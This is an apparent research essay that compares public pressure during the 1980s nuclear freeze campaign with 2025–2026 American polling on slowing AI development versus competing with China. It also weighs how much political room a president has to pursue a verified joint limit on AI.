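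Gorbachev's role is hard to dispute, since no such treaty was signed until he came to power in 1985. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that Gorbachev wanted cooperation much more than earlier Soviet leaders had, and that he replaced hardliners with officials who agreed with him. Gorbachev was also more flexible about inspections, which three-quarters of Americans had thought the Soviets would refuse. Wittner replies that Gorbachev took ideas from the Western peace movement and met its leaders often. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, likewise argues that networks of scientists and physicians influenced Soviet policy. Gorbachev said publicly that antiwar groups had shaped his thinking, although he had good diplomatic reasons to flatter them.

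Reagan's own beliefs are the hardest to separate from public pressure. In late 1983 he told his secretary of state that if "arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He seems to have been reacting to events, though few politicians would have reacted by suggesting abolition. Knopf thinks the campaign may have brought out a dislike of nuclear weapons that Reagan already had.

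There is fairly good evidence that the campaign brought talks forward, but much weaker evidence that it produced the treaty. By 1987 the campaign had lost most of its strength, and Reagan could not run for president again.

### Whether hawks pay less for conciliation

Reagan's reputation as a hawk, a leader known for favouring confrontation, may have helped him sign an agreement that would have damaged another president. Voters can't easily tell whether a deal with a rival is wise. If a dove, a leader known for favouring compromise, proposes one, they may suspect that he would have done so whatever the rival was like. A hawk's proposal is more reassuring because he would normally oppose it.

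*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested this idea with survey experiments. For the main experiment, YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 American adults in April and May 2017. Each read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027 during a tense dispute with China over the Arctic. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, and the rest read that he changed nothing. All then said whether they approved of how he was doing his job.

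Compared with changing nothing, conciliation raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and by 12 points for a hawk. Mattes and Weeks (2018) found two reasons for the 23-point difference. People were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, but the dove lost much more. Even if China responded with friendship, the dove was less popular than if he had done nothing, whereas the hawk was more popular.

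These penalties were a reaction to conciliation itself, not audience costs. The conciliation was also unusually risky, because Richards withdrew troops without getting anything in return. That is closer to the unilateral freeze that 22% of Americans supported in 1983 than to the mutual freeze that more than 70% wanted. A president who signed a verified agreement with China might lose much less support than either version of Richards did.

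The rival leader's reputation matters too. Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020) describes a follow-up by the same researchers with 1,455 respondents in November 2019. Americans disapproved more of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they didn't trust the other country to keep its side of the bargain. This fits the Cold War case, where by late 1987 twice as many Americans had a favourable view of Gorbachev as an unfavourable one, and 60% thought he was different from earlier Soviet leaders.

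Goldfien concludes that a deal between rivals is most likely when a hawk leads the democracy and a dove leads the autocracy. A hawkish reputation helps a democratic leader win over voters. An autocrat depends instead on senior officials, who usually know enough to judge a deal for themselves. Goldfien's evidence is two successful cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel. Both had this pairing, so they can't show how often other pairings fail.

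Who counts as a hawk is also uncertain. In 2018, Mattes and Weeks suggested that Donald Trump's reputation would help him make peace with North Korea, but three other political scientists argued that he could not count on any such advantage.

### Majority worry and votes

The freeze had majority support, but other issues mattered more to voters. In the Chicago Council's survey, a quarter of the public named war or the arms race as the country's biggest foreign policy problem, more than named any other. Among all the country's problems, the economy came first. The United States was in a deep recession, and unemployment had just replaced inflation as the main worry.

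Supporters of the freeze claimed that it had won them 20 to 30 House seats in November 1982, which is very unlikely. The Democrats gained about that many seats in total, so the claim would mean that the recession won them almost none.

Support in Congress also shrank once backing the freeze meant voting to cut off money for new missiles. The early resolutions had no legal force, and some members voted both for a freeze and for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. In December 1983 the campaign decided to ask Congress to stop funding the testing and deployment of new missiles, provided that the Soviets stopped too. Members could no longer support both the freeze and the MX, and the campaign lost some of its allies.

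The Democrats nevertheless put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it. Reagan won 49 of the 50 states and about 59% of the vote. If 72% of voters favoured a freeze, as in the polls of 1983, then at least 31% of voters both favoured it and voted for Reagan (59 + 72 − 100), and they would have been more than half of his supporters.

Many of these people probably cared more about the economy, which had recovered by then. Some may have agreed with Mondale about the freeze but thought Reagan was the stronger leader. Friedman (2022), in *Issue Image Tradeoffs*, found that American voters associate hawkish positions with strong leadership, and that this helps hawks in elections even after accounting for how much voters agree with their policies.

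Reagan had also given voters who feared nuclear war a reason to keep supporting him, because they could believe that he wanted to reduce the danger too. According to TIME's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, his aides urged him in the spring of 1982 to get ahead of the issue, and he announced on television that he wanted "to reduce nuclear weapons dramatically". Reductions were at least as popular as a freeze. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982) cites a Gallup poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans wanted both countries to halve their arsenals.

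Reagan's advisers feared that voters would punish him for rejecting the freeze. McFarlane recalled seeing the campaign as a threat to the missile programme in Congress and possibly to Reagan's re-election. Like the Israeli legislators who expected to suffer for defying the public, the advisers acted on a prediction about voters. Voters never punished Reagan, but by the time of the election the administration had already opened the talks.

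## American opinion in 2025 and 2026 on slowing AI and staying ahead of China

Far more Americans think AI is developing too fast than too slowly, but they may not accept a slowdown if China carried on. During the nuclear freeze debate, support for restraint fell by more than half when pollsters said the Soviets would gain an advantage. Recent AI polls allow a rough version of the same comparison, because some pollsters mention no rival and others ask people to weigh caution against falling behind.

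### Questions about speed alone

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow.

AP-NORC, a centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, got almost the same result seven months later. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Both organisations use probability samples.

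Most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is advancing too quickly, but polls differ on the size of the partisan gap. Around the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans held this view. In AP-NORC's September survey, the shares were 76% and 54%. Some Republicans may have adopted President Trump's opposition to a slowdown, or the two pollsters' samples may differ.

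AP-NORC asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI, which is a little closer to a policy question than whether AI is moving too fast. According to Fortune, about 80% considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Slightly less than half said the same of competing with China. If the shares for human control and competing with China were 80% and 47%, at least 27% of Americans consider both highly important (80 + 47 − 100). Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, so we can't tell from this question which one these people would give up.

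Doubts about AI have also grown quickly. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' survey of 10–21 July 2026 thought the social and political risks of AI were not worth the benefits, up from 27% in 2025. In the 2026 survey, 21% thought the benefits were worth the risks, and 40% said they didn't know enough to judge. 52% said there was too little regulation of AI, and 15% said there was too much.

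Support for more regulation varied within both parties. Among Republicans who do not support Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, 54% wanted more regulation, compared with 43% of moderate and conservative Democrats. The figure was 40% among MAGA Republicans and 70% among liberal Democrats.

A June 2026 poll by the London consultancy Public First produced similar results. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that American optimism about AI continued to erode, and that the poll casts doubt on whether the United States will advance fast enough to stay ahead of China. On this reading, public opinion may already constrain American efforts to stay ahead.

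### How much Americans care about leading

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but many don't feel strongly about it. For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 and asked how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. It was extremely or very important to 43%, somewhat important to 34%, and not too important or not at all important to 22%.

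Gallup found that 79% of Americans consider it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew's figure is 77% if "somewhat important" answers are added to the stronger ones, so the two results probably agree, and Gallup's 79% includes a large group with only a mild preference.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, based on a survey of 2,000 Americans, goes further and answers "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. Pew's figures support that only if calling leadership "somewhat important" counts as believing that America must win. When the conservative think tank American Compass asked about "winning the AI race", only 54% called it very or somewhat important. People may like the idea of leadership more than the idea of a race, although differences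 between the samples could also explain the lower figure.

| Group in Pew's June 2026 survey | Leadership extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 54% | 14% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 34% | 29% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 11% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 26% | 36% |
| Men | 50% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 25% |

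Opinion differs even more by age than by party. Among adults under 30, more dismiss American leadership in AI than strongly want it. But older Americans vote at higher rates, so voters probably care more about leadership than adults overall do.

Many Americans also doubt that their country is ahead in AI. In the Pew survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the United States was, while 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43% versus 30%). *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries in the Public First poll also thought China was ahead in AI capability and innovation.

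### Caution at the price of falling behind

Most American voters prefer a cautious approach to AI even when the alternative is presented as a way to stay ahead of China. When a December 2025 Fox News poll asked registered voters to choose between two approaches, 8 in 10 preferred a careful one that manages potential risks to the country, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

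However, that question mentioned no downside to the careful option, so a voter could choose it while assuming that the United States would stay ahead anyway. TIME reports that in an earlier AI Policy Institute poll, a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing to build ever more powerful AI "unconstrained by domestic regulations" to compete with China. But someone could reject that and still want to race under a few rules.

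Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a survey of 2,299 registered voters conducted from 23 to 28 March 2025. A majority, including majorities in both parties, preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. In a later survey, more Republicans favoured regulating AI than opposed it, even when the question included the possibility that regulation would give up America's advantage over China.

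Regulation is a fairly mild form of restraint, though. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June, found that most favoured measures to make the use of AI safe over either an outright ban or leaving companies alone. Voters who accept some commercial disadvantage for the sake of safety rules may not accept a halt to the most advanced research.

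Support looks much weaker when people are asked about slowing down at the risk of the country, rather than its companies, falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind was acceptable to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise staying ahead.

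These polls differ in wording, date and sample, so the apparent fall from 8 in 10 for caution to a divided public does not measure how much China affects opinion. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, measured this better in an older survey by asking the same voters the same question twice. At first, 19% preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. That rose to 33% after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, but half still preferred limits on AI development in the United States.

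| What the question included | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | Labow, September 2026 | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Speed would keep America ahead of countries like China | Balara, December 2025 | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Rules might make American companies less competitive | Change Research, March 2025 | Majority for stricter rules |
| China might become the world leader in AI | America's New Majority Project | 50% for limits, 33% for the fastest development |
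| Slowing down might mean falling behind | Goddard, September 2026 | Public split |

The 14-point rise is substantial but much smaller than the 42-point drop in the Cold War polls. The threat's true effect may be smaller still, because people who answer a question, hear about a threat and then face the same question again can easily guess that the pollster expects them to change their minds. On the other hand, respondents considered the threat only briefly, and a real campaign against an AI slowdown could repeat it for months.

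Some of the half of the public who resist slowing down may fear AI at least as much as they fear China. Suppose a woman thinks that very advanced AI could kill everyone, whoever builds it. If American companies stop and Chinese companies don't, she faces nearly the same danger, and her country loses its influence over the outcome, so her fear of AI can lead her to oppose an American pause. Her neighbour might oppose it because he thinks the danger is exaggerated. Both would give the same answer to a question about slowing down while China continues, but she would probably support a pause that stopped China too.

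### A limit that also binds China

None of these polls asked Americans about a verified halt by both countries, like the one the nuclear freeze campaigners proposed. There are still some reasons to expect a joint limit on AI to be more popular than one adopted by the United States alone.

In the March 2025 survey, Change Research found majority support for both maintaining America's lead and slowing Chinese AI development. American Compass found widespread opposition to letting companies export advanced AI chips to China. A verified limit on AI would slow Chinese development directly, so it could appeal to people with little interest in cooperation for its own sake.

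Americans have also become more willing to deal with China. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that 57% of respondents in the Chicago Council's July survey favoured friendly cooperation and engagement, while 40% wanted to limit the growth of China's power. The average rating of China on a scale from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest) was 39, up from 26 in 2024. *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (Clancy, 2026) also finds that feelings have warmed since 2021 but remain mostly cold.

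In the same Chicago Council survey, more people saw AI as a critical threat to the United States (51%) than saw China's territorial ambitions as one (41%). That comparison does not include China's AI, but it suggests that a president could present AI itself as a danger both countries share.

Brookings' *How do Americans see China?* (2026), a joint survey with the Chicago Council, shows how partisan differences might limit support for an agreement. According to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*, people of all political views considered avoiding military conflict very important. A majority of Democrats said the same of cooperation on shared problems such as climate change and arms control. Republicans wanted the United States to stay stronger than China and were uncomfortable with the two countries being equally powerful. A joint limit that held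 both countries at the same level would therefore suit many Democrats, while Republicans would want one that preserved an American lead.

Three times as many Americans think China is ahead in AI as think the United States is. An opponent of a joint limit on AI could therefore argue that it would lock in China's lead, as Reagan argued that a nuclear freeze would lock in the Soviet Union's. A president who wanted the limit would first have to persuade people that the United States was not behind.

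Distrust of China is the other obstacle. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, only 4% of respondents had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply, presumably with limits on AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* also found that Americans had little trust in China. This distrust is not a reason to reject a verified agreement, since inspections exist for countries that distrust each other. But the results suggest that support would depend heavily on whether people believed the inspections would work, which most Americans could not judge for themselves.

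A pollster could measure this by randomly assigning each respondent one of three proposals: a slowdown with no mention of China, a slowdown while China continued, or a verified slowdown in both countries. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of more than about 4 points between two groups would probably not be due to chance.

### An arms-race experiment from 2018

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) ran an experiment on rivalry with China in 2018. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* gives the wording and results. All 2,000 respondents read a short news item saying that the United States and China were investing billions in AI for weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 500. One group read nothing more. Another read a nationalist argument that America must stay ahead, which included a leaked memo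 comparing China's plans to the Manhattan Project. A third read about catastrophic accidents with AI that neither country fully understood, along with a warning from Elon Musk about a third world war. The last group read about the same accidents, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about the danger to civilisation and the good that AI could do.

Everyone then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

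| Extra text | Agreed with investing more | Agreed with cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| America must stay ahead | 48% | 46% |
| Accidents and world war | 46% | 50% |
| Accidents and the danger to civilisation | 50% | 51% |

None of the extra texts clearly changed how many people agreed, because differences of up to about 6 points could be due to chance. The nationalist text did not increase support for investment at all. The text about accidents and war may have slightly increased disagreement with investing, which rose from 14% to 20%.

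Many people almost certainly agreed with both statements. In the group that read no extra text, the two shares add up to 98%, so without any overlap, nearly everyone who was neutral or unsure about investment would have had to favour cooperation. Wanting to keep up with China can be consistent with wanting to negotiate with it. Presidents of both parties combined competition with negotiation throughout the Cold War.

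The experiment, which has a better design than asking the same people twice, found no comparable shift. This is evidence against the idea that a few sentences about China are enough to turn Americans against restraint. But everyone in it, including the group with no extra text, had just read about an arms race with China, so it couldn't measure the effect of mentioning China versus not mentioning it. The experiment is also old. In 2018, 46% of respondents rated American AI research above average or best in the world and 53% said the same of Chinese research, a much smaller gap than Pew found in 2026 with a more direct question.

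### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

AI was a newly prominent issue in the congressional elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres.

Candidates could take up all these complaints without saying what they would do about China. A rule that keeps children away from certain chatbots would not set the United States back in an international race. Data centres are a partial exception because they supply the computing power for AI. A county that blocks one slows American AI very slightly, but its voters probably object because of their electricity bills.

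The news outlet Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That fits the polls, in which few voters named AI as a top issue and far more named the economy. It also fits the fact that neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI. Labow reports that before the election, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

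Transformer also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour AI safety did well. This is limited evidence of what voters want, because a group can do well by backing candidates who would have won anyway, and the wide margins in this election make it hard to separate a group's influence from the general swing. Still, members of Congress who had expected the industry's money to end the career of anyone who supported regulation now have less reason to believe it.

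That change in expectations could matter more than the votes did, because politicians often act on what they expect voters to do, as Reagan's advisers did during the freeze campaign. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but notes that it would still need Trump's signature.

In the AP-NORC survey, 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI and 67% disapproved. Some of those who disapproved must disapprove of nearly everything he does, so the result does not show that two-thirds of Americans object to his refusal to slow AI down. But it does make it hard to argue that public demand is forcing him to race.

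### Trump, Xi and the September visit

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and Trump planned to raise it again when Xi visited Washington on 24 September. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reports that Trump said in July, "We're leading China. We want to keep it that way," and added that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win. Period." He argued from the value of being ahead and did not appeal to what voters wanted.

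It is unclear whether the visit produced any commitment on AI. If it did, Trump's position had not visibly changed two weeks later, when Fortune reported that he had pushed back against slowing AI because China might gain an advantage. By then, the heads of companies that build the most advanced models had themselves called for a slowdown to give regulation time to catch up. EconoTimes reports that, despite friendlier language between the two governments, the United States continued to restrict the movement of certain technologies and China responded with similar measures.

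China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, published an article on American opinion of China three weeks after the planned visit. *Moderating shift in US views still underway* (2026) quotes experts who thought warmer feelings towards China, particularly among young Americans, could leave more room for a less confrontational relationship. They also warned that American opinion was still changing.

The diplomacy may have influenced the polls as well. AP-NORC began its survey on the day Xi was due at the White House, and interviews for the Brookings survey began the next day. Americans who had just seen friendly pictures of the two leaders may have cared less than usual about competing with China. The September visit can't fully explain the results, because the Chicago Council had already found majority support for cooperation in July. But Trump's May meeting with Xi could have affected that survey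 similarly.

### How much room a president has

One view is that American voters now leave a president free to seek limits on AI. Eight times as many people think AI is developing too fast as think it is developing too slowly. Even after considering the threat of China taking the lead, more voters chose limiting AI than developing it as fast as possible. Few people rank AI among their top issues, and those who do are often worried about it. On this view, a president who slowed AI down would annoy a small minority of voters and please a larger minority.

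The opposing view is that these polls measure opinion before the political fight over a pause has begun. If a president paused American AI, opponents would call it surrender to China, and the split in the Politico poll suggests that many Americans would be receptive. The political risk would also grow over time. If a Chinese company released a clearly better model during the pause, many people could begin to vote on an issue that few vote on now.

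The party figures suggest that this danger would be greatest for a Republican. In the Chicago Council's survey, 61% of Republicans supported the MAGA movement, Trump's most loyal group, and 63% of those supporters wanted to limit China's power. So about 38% of all Republicans held both views, and they could seriously hurt a Republican member of Congress in a primary election. A Democratic president would depend less on people who insist on American leadership, but might face more suspicion of being weak, as the dove did in the experiment by Mattes and Weeks.

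Trump cannot run again, and his reputation for toughness might once have helped him win public support for a deal with China. He has since softened his language about China considerably, so some voters may no longer see an agreement as a hawk's reluctant choice.

The two views are partly about different policies. The evidence favours the first view on domestic safety rules, because majorities in both parties accepted them even if they put American companies at some disadvantage. The second view is more convincing on a long American pause while China continued, because the public does not clearly support falling behind, even though 63% see a real possibility of destruction. A verified limit on both countries lies between these cases. It would answer the main objection to a pause and slow Chinese AI, as most Americans say they want, but any report of cheating could weaken support for it.

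A president could therefore seek limits on AI despite public fear of losing to China, though that fear restricts the kind of limits he could safely accept. Trump's claim that America is ahead would help him, because people who believe it have less reason to worry that a joint limit would leave China in front. Republicans, whose support he would most need, are the Americans most inclined to believe it.
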